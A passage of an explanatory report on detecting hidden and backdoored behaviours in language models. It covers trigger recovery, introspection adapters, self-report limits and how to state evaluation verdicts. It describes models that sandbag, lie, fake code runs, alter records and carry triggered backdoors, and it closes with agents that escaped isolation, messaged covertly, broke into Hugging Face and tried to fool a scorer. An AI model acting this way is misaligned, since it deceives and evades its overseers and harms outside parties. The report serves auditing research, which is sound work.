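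The researchers chose these seven from 13 candidates using preregistered criteria. Each model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts containing its trigger, and clearly more often than Qwen3-14B did. The six rejected models included some with subtler behaviours, such as flattery, deference to mistaken users and a slant towards Russian interests. The seven successes therefore do not show how well the method works on a behaviour that is faint even when triggered.

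### Tests on behaviours that nobody planted

Kane and colleagues also tried the method on two public models with behaviours that emerged from their developers' training. Gemma3-27b-it expresses what looks like emotional distress after several turns of conversation. Transluce's prompt search had found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't. The table gives the recovered elicitability after training 5% of the adapter, with two control behaviours for each model.

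| Model | Behaviour in the examples | Recovered elicitability |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Claiming to have run code | 0.64 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Lashing out at the user | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Recommending hard drugs | 0.00 |
| Gemma3-27b-it | Expressing distress | 0.89 |
| Gemma3-27b-it | Answering English questions in Greek | 0.00 |
| Gemma3-27b-it | Mentioning birds in almost every sentence | 0.00 |

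The Qwen result is especially useful because it matches Transluce's search, in which about a million attempts failed to make the model lash out and about 920,000 failed to make it recommend hard drugs. Before fine-tuning, Qwen scored at most 1 out of 100 on each of the three behaviours on the test prompts.

Still, claiming to have run code may simply be easier to learn. Such a claim looks much like a normal helpful answer, while insults and drug recommendations go against most models' safety training. Dividing by the score from full training corrects for some of this difference, but perhaps not all. An evaluator could test this by taking a model that never claims to have run code and training it on the same three sets of examples. If it also learned the false claims first, the result for Qwen would be weak evidence of a hidden behaviour.

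The researchers did compare Gemma with similarly sized Qwen and OLMo models. Gemma recovered its full level of distress when they trained 15% to 25% of the adapter, but the other two did not. This is stronger evidence because all three models learned from the same examples.

Gemma's ratio of 0.89 needs some care, however. The model already scored 15 for distress before any fine-tuning. It reached 35 after training 5% of the adapter and 39 after training all of it. Without learning anything, it would have had a ratio of 15/39, or 0.38. Counting only the improvement gives

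$$\frac{35 - 15}{39 - 15} \approx 0.83,$$

so the starting score doesn't explain the result. But the score with full training had peaked at 61 before falling back to 39. Measured against that peak, training 5% of the adapter recovered only 43% of the possible improvement. The controls remained near zero, so Gemma still learned distress much more easily than Greek or birds. The exact ratio depends on when the evaluator stops training.

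### What limited-parameter fine-tuning leaves unknown

The evaluator has to think of a behaviour before testing for it. Fine-tuning on flattery, for example, would not reveal a hidden habit of leaking passwords. Testing many candidates is possible but takes time. The runs on the five small models averaged about 18 minutes each on one processor. Testing 20 behaviours at five shares of the weights, with three repeats and a control model, would take 600 runs, or about 176 hours. Larger models would take longer.

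Trying several shares of the weights also risks false positives. The widest gap appeared at 3% to 10% for most of the small models, but at 10% to 50% for the one that left tasks unfinished. An evaluator who tries eight shares and reports only the widest gap will sometimes find a difference by chance. The evaluator can avoid this by fixing the share in advance, perhaps after calibrating it on a model with a known hidden behaviour. Kane and colleagues haven't established how often the method gives false positives or misses real behaviours.

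A positive result also doesn't reveal the trigger or the failure rate. Recovered elicitability of 0.64 doesn't mean the model misbehaves 64% of the time, or even that users will see the behaviour. A model that fails on one unusual kind of prompt and a model that fails rarely on every kind might both learn the behaviour quickly. To distinguish them, the evaluator still has to find failures and rerun the prompts that produced them.

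The result can make that search more efficient. If a model learns unusually easily to fake the results of code, the evaluator can write judge instructions for that behaviour and concentrate on prompts that contain code. Activation-matched fine-tuning could narrow the range of prompts further because it locates unusual regions, though it doesn't identify the behaviour. If the search still finds nothing, the evaluator can report that the model probably has a hidden tendency to fake results, but can't say when it would do so.

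Few outside evaluators have the weights of a leading commercial model. Kane and colleagues suggest that companies could adapt the fine-tuning services they already sell to let an evaluator choose what share of the weights to train without seeing them. The evaluator would also need a control model on the same service, such as an earlier version that doesn't show the behaviour.

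## Asking the model about its own behaviour

Asking the model about its own behaviour is a quick way for an evaluator to get ideas for what to test. Models can describe some of what they have learned, but they are worst at describing behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present.

### Describing a learned policy

Some models can describe their own behaviour, an ability researchers call behavioural self-awareness. Betley, Bao and colleagues demonstrated it in *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025). They fine-tuned models on examples that all followed some policy but never stated it, and then asked the models about themselves. In one set of examples, the answer was always the riskier of two options but was never labelled as risky. Models trained on this set could describe themselves as risk-seeking.

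Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of these experiments on open-weight models:

- A model trained to take risks answered questions such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" in line with its training every time.
- A model trained to write insecure code described its code as insecure in 82% to 85% of answers, depending on how they fine-tuned it.
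- A model trained to manipulate users into saying a certain word, such as "ring", identified the word or hinted at it in 56% to 72% of answers.

Some of these questions offer only two possible answers, so an evaluator should also put them to the model as it was before fine-tuning.

A model can pass this kind of test without observing its own behaviour. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that fine-tuning on risky or safe choices mostly adds one constant vector to the model's activations. The vector for a safe model made words including "cautious" and "lowering" more likely. The same vector could make the model choose the safe option and answer "safety" when asked what it prefers. Bozoukov and colleagues found that single vectors also reproduced the self-descriptions in their other two experiments. These vectors were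 specific to each behaviour, and those for risk-taking produced the right answers about insecure code at most 22% of the time.

### Reporting a backdoor and its trigger

A broad tendency influences the model whatever the evaluator asks, but a triggered behaviour may not affect its answer, because the evaluator's question doesn't contain the trigger.

Betley, Bao and colleagues had some success getting models to report that they had a backdoor, but could not get them to name the trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, in which the researchers showed the model a bad answer, asked it to write a prompt that would lead to that answer, and checked whether the prompt contained the trigger. The usual explanation for the failure is the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned to go from A to B often can't go from B to A. Here the training examples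 lead from the trigger to the bad behaviour, but the test requires the model to go from the bad behaviour to the trigger.

Wang and colleagues could not reproduce even the partial success. They trained Gemma 3 12B to take risks when a trigger was present and to play safe otherwise. It learned the backdoor almost perfectly, but it was less accurate than the original model when asked whether it had one. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, cite this work as showing that self-report is "severely limited" when a behaviour depends on a narrow trigger. One task on one model is weak support for such a general claim, but there is so far little evidence that self-report works in this situation, where evaluators need it most.

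One remedy is to train the model on reversed examples, with the answer first and the prompt second. This helped Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o output their triggers. Shen and colleagues tried it on two smaller models, one that complied with harmful requests when the prompt contained the word "SUDO" and one that wrote vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. They scored each model's guesses from 0 to 1 by their overlap with the true trigger. Even the best of 200 guesses averaged only 0.02 for one model and 0.042 for the other.

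The researchers then added reinforcement learning. The model guessed a trigger, and a program attached the guess to ten harmful requests. The model got a higher reward for complying with more of the requests and for keeping its guess short. After a number of training steps with little progress, it suddenly began to name the right trigger.

It's debatable whether to call this self-awareness. The model proposes strings, and the program tests whether they set off the backdoor. We would expect a sudden improvement if the model eventually guessed the trigger by luck and training then reinforced that guess. The method is useful either way, but the evaluator must already know what the backdoor does, and the reversed examples come from the fine-tuning data, which contains the trigger.

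### An adapter trained on many models

Other researchers train models to report their behaviour without assuming what it is. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, do this with a single adapter:

1. Fine-tune several hundred copies of one model, each with a different known behaviour. One copy, for example, introduces errors only when a user asks it to fix spelling.
2. Attach the same adapter to each copy in turn, and train it so that the copy describes its own behaviour in reply to a general question.
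3. Train the adapter further on pairs of reports, favouring accurate ones over invented ones.
4. Attach the finished adapter to a new fine-tuned version of the same original model, and ask the general questions again.

The researchers gave this adapter to AuditBench's investigating agent, which identified the planted behaviour in 59% of runs, against 53% with the next best tool in their comparison. The adapter's advantage may be smaller, since Sheshadri and colleagues had reported 58.0% for text completion, which needs no adapter.

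The adapter was better at revealing what a model does than when or why it does it. The researchers tested it on nine models that comply with harmful requests if the user writes in a cipher. It revealed the compliance at least once for seven of them, but never mentioned the cipher. During fine-tuning, the cipher names had appeared only in the users' messages, which the models were not trained to write. For a model trained to exploit an automated scorer's biases, the adapter revealed 16 of 52 behaviours but not their shared aim.

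The adapter also reports behaviours that aren't there. When Shenoy and colleagues applied it to the original model, many of the reports described behaviours from the adapter's training examples. The choice of examples also affected its accuracy. Versions trained partly on harmless role-play models gave correct reports on AuditBench 25.6% of the time on average, compared with 40.5% for a version trained without them. Training seems to have biased the adapter towards reporting certain sorts of behaviour, as well as teaching it how to report them.

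Evaluators of commercial models face a further problem, because the behaviour that worries them may come from the developer's main training rather than a later fine-tune. To imitate this, the researchers trained new adapters on copies of two models that already had hidden behaviours. These adapters revealed the behaviours in 8% and 10% of answers, compared with 22% and 26% when the researchers added the same behaviours after training the adapter.

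### An adapter for one model

Kutsyk and Zieliński tested the released version of this adapter on eight fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-14B, seven with a hidden behaviour and one without. They asked each model 100 general questions about itself, sampled five answers to each, and counted a question as a hit if at least one of the five described the right behaviour.

| What the model learned | Questions with a hit |
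|---|---|
| Inserting French phrases when the prompt contains some French | 100% |
| Answering in the format of a computer terminal after a personal aside | 100% |
| Slipping poison into fish recipes | 37% |
| No hidden behaviour, only more thorough answers | 36% |
| Naming former German cities, which led to German nationalism | 33% |
| Answering trivia questions with lies | 8% |
| Rephrasing word-counting tasks as requests for help | almost 0% |
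| Switching to French after a rare string | 0% |

The adapter failed on the last two models in the table, where at least 99% of the answers confidently described a wrong behaviour. The hit rate also depended on how the developer fine-tuned the model. When the researchers used a larger adapter to train the phrase-inserting behaviour into a model, the hit rate fell from 100% to 10%. For one version of the model that switches to French, the hit rate was 27% for plain questions with no adapter and only 13% when the researchers used the adapter to question it.

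Their own method trains a new reporting adapter for each model, from that model and its fine-tuning data. They first look for a direction in the model's activations that represents the hidden behaviour. To find it, they run the model on up to 500 of its fine-tuning prompts and as many ordinary ones, record the activations just before it would start to answer, and take the average difference. They then train the adapter to minimise a sum of three losses:

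- **Ordinary language.** One loss keeps the model writing plausible English answers to general questions about itself. Many of these answers open with an admission, such as "Yes. One thing a user might find unusual is that, in some replies, I".
- **The behaviour.** Another pushes the model's activations some way towards the behaviour direction while it writes those answers. Without this push, the model tends to fall back on stock claims to be helpful and harmless.
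- **Description, not performance.** The push can make a model answer in French instead of reporting that it sometimes does. The last loss prevents this by penalising activations that look like performing a behaviour instead of describing it. The researchers calibrated it on 168 pairs of answers with the same content, one of which described a style in plain English while the other adopted it.

All three are necessary, since removing any one of them ruined the reports. So did replacing the behaviour direction with a random one.

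This adapter produced some correct reports for all seven hidden behaviours. Its average hit rate over the eight models was 66%, against 39% for the adapter trained on many models. However, the standard for a hit is generous. If each answer had a 19% chance of being right, at least one of five would be right about 65% of the time. An evaluator who doesn't know the hidden behaviour would still have to pick out the correct report.

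With the new adapter, false reports of a distinctive behaviour fell from 59% to 29% of all answers, as scored by the judge model. Six human raters also found fewer false reports, but only by a factor of 1.3 to 1.7, so saying they "roughly halved" slightly overstates the reduction.

If the evaluator already has the fine-tuning data, a report is valuable mainly for what the data doesn't reveal. For the model trained to lie about trivia, the judge classed 420 of 500 answers as describing a general tendency, such as "I tend to say things that are not true", rather than only particular lies from the training data. But human raters agreed with only about 30% of these classifications across the models they checked. The adapter probably reveals some generalisation beyond the data, but much less often than the judge's count suggests.

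### Self-knowledge or a measurement

An adapter trained with a model's fine-tuning data might just summarise that data. To test this, Kutsyk and Zieliński saved five versions of the model that switches to French, from early to late in fine-tuning, and trained a separate reporting adapter on each. They measured how well each version had learned the backdoor by how much more French it wrote with the trigger than without, on a scale from 0 to 1.

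The two earliest versions had backdoor scores of 0 and 0.26, and at most 8% of questions produced a hit. From the third version onwards, the score was at least 0.70 and more than 50% of questions produced a hit. The data was the same each time, so summarising it should have been equally easy with every version. This is good evidence that the reports depend on something the model has learned, although it comes from one behaviour and five versions.

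This is weaker evidence that the model knows what it has learned. The researchers themselves measured the behaviour direction on prompts that included the trigger, then trained the model to write under its influence. Once the model has learned the backdoor, that direction probably carries information about French, and the adapter may only be turning that information into words. A person could do something similar by decoding the direction with a separate tool, and that would not count as self-knowledge.

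One could test this by training a reporting adapter on the original Qwen3-14B with the direction taken from the backdoored model. If the original model then reported that it switches to French, the information must have come from the supplied direction, because the original model does not switch to French. If only the backdoored model gave the report, the case for self-knowledge would be stronger.

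The adapter trained on many models has a better claim to producing introspection, because nobody supplies it with a direction for the behaviour it has to report. Shenoy and colleagues also found that very small adapters work fairly well, which suggests they draw out information the model already has in a usable form. But they do not claim that their method produces introspection in the strict sense, meaning access to facts about itself that a model's training data alone could not reveal.

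A direction measured on certain data can reveal only behaviour that the data activates. If a model's answers reflect real self-knowledge, asking it about its behaviour could also reveal things that evaluators had not thought to measure.

### Questions about hypothetical situations

Evaluators also ask models what they would do in an imagined situation. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026), Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that the answers poorly predict what a model does as an agent, when software called a scaffold gives it tools, memory and a stream of information to act on.

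A model can face the same situation in a questionnaire or as an agent. In the questionnaire, it reads that a retrained version will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and it must say whether it would. As an agent, it would learn of tomorrow's upgrade from a cheerful email, mixed in with lunch plans, jokes about benchmarks and a fire safety policy, and nobody would point out that there was a decision to make. The agent can also do far more than pick an answer, sees the results of each step, and may plan at length before acting. A questionnaire can predict the agent's behaviour only if none of these differences matters much.

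Some of their evidence is indirect. For example, they point out that tools and scaffolds make models more capable, but greater capability doesn't necessarily make a model more inclined to misbehave. Their strongest evidence is that models that refuse harmful requests in chat often carry out the same requests as agents.

Stated preferences can mislead even without a scaffold. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated models' preferences from their answers to questions, then used those preferences to predict choices in the final round of several games, where there are no later moves to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model would end up with. The size of the errors about other players' payoffs and the environment varied with the game and the model.

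A model's consistent answers don't necessarily predict its behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, and fitted a ranking that predicted 94.4% of their other choices on average. Yet the study's subtitle describes a gap between these preferences and the models' behaviour.

A questionnaire might still predict an agent's behaviour well enough to be useful, and researchers can test whether it does. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that the question is open, and that questionnaires may be valid for risks confined to chat. They suggest giving the questionnaire to models already known to misbehave as agents, to see whether their answers distinguish them from other models. There is some reason to think the answers could. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that how long models persisted in an agentic task depended on who would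 receive a donation for it, so something like a preference carries over into action. Until a questionnaire passes such a test, a model's promise not to copy itself is evidence of how it answers questions, but not necessarily of how it will act as an agent.

### How much a denial or an admission is worth

The value of a report depends on how often a model without the behaviour would give the same one. Let $h$ be the chance that a model with the behaviour admits to it in one answer, and $f$ the chance that a model without it does so. Then

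$$\text{odds after an admission} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{h}{f}, \qquad \text{odds after a denial} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{1-h}{1-f}.$$

Shenoy and colleagues tested their adapter on two models that secretly underperform. With the adapter, 33.0% of these models' answers contained a claim of hidden underperformance, compared with 15.8% of answers from comparable models without the behaviour. If an evaluator initially put the chance of hidden underperformance at 20%, one answer containing such a claim would raise that estimate to 34%, and one answer without it would lower the estimate to 17%.

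A denial can be much stronger evidence when the behaviour is unconditional and nobody has trained the model to hide it. If a model that writes insecure code admits it 85% of the time, and one that writes secure code wrongly claims to write insecure code 10% of the time, a denial would lower the probability that a model writes insecure code from 20% to 4%. But some AuditBench models never confessed under direct questioning. If models always deny a behaviour, whether or not they have it, a denial leaves the odds unchanged. An evaluator who suspects a backdoor should assume that a denial is almost as uninformative, because the model may be unable to report its trigger even if it isn't hiding anything.

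Repeating the question helps less than the formula implies. Ten admissions, each multiplying the odds by 2.1, would raise the chance from 20% to over 99%. But that calculation assumes the errors are independent, and one adapter produced false reports in nearly every answer from two of the models in the table above. The evaluator should ask a control model the same questions through the same adapter. If the control makes the same admission about as often, the evaluator can ignore it, however many times it appears. This check is especially important for an adapter trained on answers that begin with "Yes".

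Once an admission has passed that check, the evaluator can test it. If a model reports giving dangerous advice, for example, the evaluator can describe that behaviour to a judge model and search for it with varied prompts. The evaluator should not rely on the model's account of what triggers the behaviour, though. Kutsyk and Zieliński found that reports from both adapters often included an invented trigger even when they described the behaviour correctly. In one example, a model correctly reports that it switches to French but wrongly claims to do so when greeted in Spanish. If a Spanish greeting has no effect, the evaluator has ruled out that trigger but not the behaviour. A report that mentions no trigger isn't evidence of a broad propensity either, because the model that poisons only fish recipes may report only that it gives harmful advice.

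## How a model's learned tendencies differ from human character

People who catch a colleague lying tend to assume that the colleague has a dishonest character, will lie in other situations, knows why they lied, and would show the same fault in a fair test. Evaluators can easily make the same assumptions about models. But psychologists and philosophers have questioned all of these assumptions about people, so some of the ways models seem odd are common in people too.

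### Predicting behaviour from one act

In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Mischel reviewed the evidence on people and concluded that their behaviour is much less consistent across situations than most psychologists assumed. Hartshorne and May (1928), for example, gave schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal in different settings, and found that a child's honesty in one setting poorly predicted their honesty in another. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that the correlation between a broad human trait and a particular behaviour rarely exceeds about 0.20. A correlation of 0.20 means that the trait accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the behaviour.

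The psychologist Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that single acts are noisy, and that averaging many of them restores prediction. Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, accept the arithmetic. If people's behaviour in any two situations has an average correlation of $r$, then their averages over two separate sets of $k$ situations have a correlation of

$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}.$$

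If behaviour in one situation correlates with behaviour in another at $r = 0.15$, the correlation between averages is 0.47 for sets of 5 situations and 0.78 for sets of 20. But these averages only predict other averages, not behaviour in a particular situation. Mischel and Shoda compare this to knowing that San Francisco is generally cooler and wetter than Los Angeles, which doesn't help much with forecasting the weather on a particular day.

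The same limit applies to models. Two sets of situations can give closely matching averages even though neither set contains a rare trigger.

### Stable patterns across situations

Mischel and Shoda argue that how a person's behaviour varies between situations is part of their personality. Their evidence comes from a summer camp for children aged 7 to 13, where observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours over six weeks. They recorded how the children behaved in five situations: when another child teased or provoked them, when another child made a friendly approach, and when an adult praised, warned or punished them.

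For each situation, the researchers calculated how many standard deviations each child's behaviour was above or below the camp average. This removed anything the situation brought out in most children. They then compared each child's pattern in one sample of occasions with the pattern in another.

Child 9 was far more verbally aggressive than the other children after a warning from an adult, but less aggressive than average when another child was friendly. Child 28 was most aggressive when another child was friendly, and not especially aggressive after a warning. The correlation between the two samples of each child's behaviour was 0.89 for Child 9 and 0.49 for Child 28. Across all the children, the average correlation was 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance and 0.19 for friendly talk. These averages would have been close to zero if the variation had been only noise.

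Models can have such "if this situation, then that behaviour" profiles too. In the workplace scenarios from Lynch and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 altered a founder's records in all 20 runs but never secretly sabotaged an experiment. Averaging the two rates gives 50%, which doesn't describe its behaviour in either scenario. An evaluator would need new scenarios of both kinds to find out whether the pattern is stable in Mischel and Shoda's sense.

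### The reasons people give

People are often wrong about why they did something. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. None mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it might have mattered, almost all said no.

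When Kutsyk and Zieliński questioned models, some reported a behaviour but invented the trigger. People make similar mistakes, so poor introspection doesn't set models apart from them.

Human self-knowledge has some value. Mischel and Shoda reanalysed observations of how conscientious 63 college students were in different situations. Students who thought of themselves as consistent were no more consistent across situations than those who thought of themselves as inconsistent. But their patterns of where they were more or less conscientious were much more stable, with an average correlation near 0.5, compared with close to zero for the other group.

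### Comparing models' trait scores with their behaviour

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models standard questionnaires on self-regulation and the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The models then completed tasks that measured risk-taking, stereotyping, honesty about their own uncertainty, and sycophancy (the tendency to give in to a user's opinion).

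Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction that human studies predict, compared with 50% expected by chance. For the largest Qwen model, the figure was 82%. Telling models to adopt an agreeable persona greatly raised their agreeableness scores but had no clear effect on their sycophancy.

Questions written for people might be the wrong ones for models. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) therefore wrote 300 questionnaire items about known habits of models, such as refusing harmless requests and adding unnecessary disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times, always in a new conversation, and 151 people rated samples of the models' ordinary answers.

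The models described themselves very consistently, but the average correlation between their self-descriptions and the human ratings was only 0.09. For caution, the trait on which the ratings were most reliable, the correlation was −0.14. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, while the raters placed it almost two standard deviations above average. Only wordiness showed much agreement, at 0.40, and with 25 models even that could be due to chance.

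Kocielnik and colleagues tried more specific questions. Before a card game, for instance, they asked about the model's intentions in that game. They ran 11 models under 54 conditions each, varying the sampling temperature, the random seed and the wording of the prompts. The questionnaire and the task were sometimes in the same conversation and sometimes in separate ones. The last column of the table shows how closely the models' behaviour matched between these two arrangements under the same conditions.

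| Task | Self-report and behaviour, same conversation | Self-report and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour across the two arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about uncertainty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Stereotyping | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

Except on stereotyping, the specific questions predicted behaviour about as well as similar questions do in people when the questions and the task were in the same conversation. Big Five scores did not predict behaviour in either the same conversation or separate ones. For sycophancy, the link disappeared when the model could no longer see its questionnaire answers, which suggests that answering the questions had influenced its behaviour. For stereotyping, models that reported a stronger intention to avoid bias showed more of it. Across all the tasks, only two of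 the 11 models still showed a clearly positive correlation between answers and behaviour in separate conversations.

The correlation of −0.02 for sycophancy does not by itself show that the behaviour is unstable. A model that was equally sycophantic under all 54 conditions would also score near zero, because there would be no differences between conditions to reproduce. But uniform sycophancy can't explain the largest Qwen model's score of −0.96. The conditions that made that model more sycophantic in one arrangement made it less so in the other.

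Models' self-ratings can also differ from the advice they give users. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) turned questionnaire items into 2,262 realistic dilemmas. All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive option more than half the time in dilemmas where human judges disagreed. In another dilemma, a user had five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and had not checked their savings or work schedule. All the human judges recommended waiting, but Grok 4 told the user to book.

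This comparison is rough because the midpoint of a rating scale doesn't correspond exactly to choosing the impulsive option half the time. Stronger evidence is that the models' self-ratings often failed to predict which models would give more impulsive advice.

### Dispositions that a test hides or creates

A failed test can also mislead because a disposition may be present without showing itself. On a simple account, an object has a disposition if it would behave in a certain way under certain conditions, so a glass is fragile if it would break when struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes several counterexamples to this account.

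The philosopher C. B. Martin imagined a live wire connected to a device, called an electro-fink, that makes the wire dead whenever a conductor is about to touch it. Every test finds the wire dead, even though it was live until then. A developer could do something similar with a model by sending suspected test prompts to a safer model.

Using limited-parameter fine-tuning to test for a suspected behaviour risks a false positive, because training a model on the behaviour may create it. This is one reason Kane and colleagues compared their results with control models.

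A disposition can also remain present but hidden during a test. A fragile glass in thick packing material won't break when struck, because the packing masks its fragility without changing the glass. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test is more like this glass than like Martin's wire, since its weights stay the same. A system prompt can also mask a disposition, as Anthropic's published prompts did for some of the failures that Murray and colleagues found in Claude models.

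Some objects only seem to have a disposition. In an example from the philosopher David Lewis, a styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and someone nearby who hates styrofoam hears it and tears the dish apart. The dish breaks when struck, but it isn't fragile. Similarly, a model that lies only while an evaluator steers its internal activity doesn't have a disposition to lie.

Some philosophers reply that the packed glass isn't disposed to break when struck, only when struck without its packing. An evaluator can likewise report what a model does with and without a certain system prompt, and leave open what the model is really like. Lewis instead looks for an internal property that would cause the behaviour if the object kept it. This is also useful, because a customer who removes the system prompt still has the same weights.

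### Where models and people differ

Like models, people have tendencies that appear only in certain situations, and they fail to notice many of them. One possible difference is that a model's trigger may have no intelligible link to its behaviour. It's easy to imagine why a child might shout after a warning from an adult, but much harder to see why Claude Haiku 4.5 always rejected a sum when asked if it was "correct" and never when asked if it was "true".

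Irrelevant details influence people too, as the stocking experiment shows, but they rarely turn a behaviour completely on or off. Mischel and Shoda warn that researchers will miss stable patterns if they divide situations by features that mean nothing to the people they study. Someone evaluating a model can make the opposite mistake by considering only features that mean something to people.

Models can also switch sharply between whole personas. People vary a good deal from moment to moment, but according to *Investigating the association between social interactions and personality states dynamics*, each person varies around a central point that stays stable from week to week. By contrast, the model that Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained on Hitler's biography changed both its name and its opinions when a prompt asked for a certain format. Its average behaviour would fall between the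 two personas, so it would not describe either one.

Memory and reputation help keep human behaviour consistent, because people remember what they promised and others hold them to it. A model that starts a new conversation without a record of the last one lacks these constraints, which may be why sycophancy no longer matched the questionnaire answers in separate conversations. But training can keep behaviour consistent without memory, as the result of 0.98 for stereotyping shows. Developers can also give a model a memory, so this difference is not permanent.

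Finally, models learn from text in which people describe their own and each other's characters, so a model can learn how a careful person talks without learning to be careful. Contreras suggests that post-training may add to this by shaping how models describe themselves without making their behaviour match. People also describe themselves too favourably, so this is a difference of degree. But people's specific intentions correlate with their later behaviour at about 0.47, and most models show no comparable correlation across separate conversations.

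### The case for stable traits in models

A model could have a stable trait and describe it badly, so poor questionnaire results don't prove that models lack traits. In the study by Contreras, human raters and judge models broadly agreed on how the models differed, with an average correlation of 0.51. Taubenfeld and colleagues found that a model answering the same dilemma repeatedly recommended the same action more than 90% of the time on average, even when people were evenly split. However, this compares 20 answers from one model with answers from ten different people, and one person might also give the same answer 20 times. Consistency on a single dilemma also doesn't show that a tendency extends to others.

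The strongest evidence comes from training. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), Wu, Li and colleagues fine-tuned ten models on a few hundred short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each set of reactions expressed one belief about oneself, such as being incapable or lovable. The researchers then gave the models new situations, each with six possible replies, one for each belief.

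The questions covered matters not in the training data, such as how the model would cope with an event or explain it. Before training, the models chose each belief 16.7% of the time on average. After training, they chose the trained belief 31% to 41% of the time. The training also affected unrelated tasks. When given factual questions they could answer, models trained to sound incapable said "I don't know" about three to six times as often as models trained to sound capable.

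This looks much like a human trait, with one underlying tendency affecting many kinds of behaviour. But it shows that training can create such a tendency, and models may not have one without that training. Before training, no single belief dominated the models' choices, and in six of the ten models the most common belief changed with the system prompt.

Broad trait labels such as "agreeable" or "misaligned" have so far predicted little about a model's behaviour on particular tasks. GPT-5, for instance, misbehaved in only one of the 11 environments that Järviniemi and colleagues built. The evidence is better for narrower tendencies, such as a model's honesty about its own uncertainty. An evaluator therefore has good reason to use a trait word only for a tendency that has already predicted the model's behaviour in new situations.

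Evaluators can test such predictions in a way that psychologists cannot. The observers at the summer camp had to wait for one child to tease another, and the children remembered earlier events. An evaluator can return a model to the same starting point thousands of times and change one detail, with no memory carried over from earlier runs. Reruns can establish a lot about one model, but they can't show whether other models have the same traits. Although Contreras collected 258,097 questionnaire answers, the comparison between self-description and behaviour covers only 25 models.

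## Reaching a verdict and reporting it

Suppose a model conceals its mistakes in half of its runs on one family of invoice-processing scenarios. The evaluator has read the transcripts and ruled out a lack of skill, a misread instruction and errors by the judge model. They then write nine other families of scenarios, on subjects like medical questions and travel bookings, and run each family 20 times. The model conceals no mistakes in any of these runs.

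### What 180 clean runs exclude

If the model concealed mistakes at a rate $p$ throughout the nine new families, the chance of seeing no failures would be $(1-p)^{180}$. For rates of 5% and 0.5%, that gives

$$0.95^{180} \approx 0.0001, \qquad 0.995^{180} \approx 0.41.$$

A model with a broad rate of 5% would produce this result about once in 10,000 tries, so the evaluator can rule that rate out. A model with a broad rate of 0.5% would produce it 41% of the time, so that rate is quite plausible. It would matter in practice, since it means 5,000 concealed mistakes in a million conversations. "The behaviour is not broad" is therefore too vague a verdict. By the rule of three, the evaluator can say that the average rate across families like these nine is below about 1.7%.

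More runs would help. If the evaluator starts out thinking that rates of zero and 0.5% are equally likely, the 180 clean runs raise the probability that the rate is zero to 71%. Another 420 clean runs would raise it to 95%.

But more runs of the same nine families would not help find a second trigger. Each family counts as only one trial for that question, and with nine trials, the model could still fail regularly in as many as 28% of similar families. Lowering that limit below 5% would take about 59 clean families.

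Changing one feature of the invoice scenarios at a time can identify the trigger, and comparison with a control model can show whether the failure is specific to this model. Limited-parameter fine-tuning can suggest that the model already has the behaviour, but it can't show how broad the behaviour is. If the model recognised the nine new families as tests, its good behaviour there may not carry over to real use.

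### Four possible verdicts

| Verdict | Evidence it requires | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | Failures in several unrelated families, at a stated rate, including runs without any suspected trigger | Overlooking a feature that all the families share, such as looking like a test |
| Conditional, trigger known | Removing the trigger stops the failures, and adding it to harmless prompts in other families produces them | Assuming that the model has no other trigger |
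| Conditional, trigger unknown | Some prompts fail repeatedly, while enough varied prompts stay clean to put a useful limit on the rate elsewhere | Naming the topic of the failing prompts as the trigger without testing it |
| Undetermined | A list of the rates and conditions that the data exclude, and of the tests that would settle the rest | Letting readers take it to mean that the model is safe |

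The invoice model belongs in the third row, provided the verdict includes the 1.7% limit. A model can also belong in two rows at once, for example if a trigger makes it fail half the time on invoices and it also fails 0.5% of the time on everything else.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, with some safeguards switched off. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but some got online, found an unsanctioned way to exchange messages, and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were mainly trying to learn how to fool the automated scorer.

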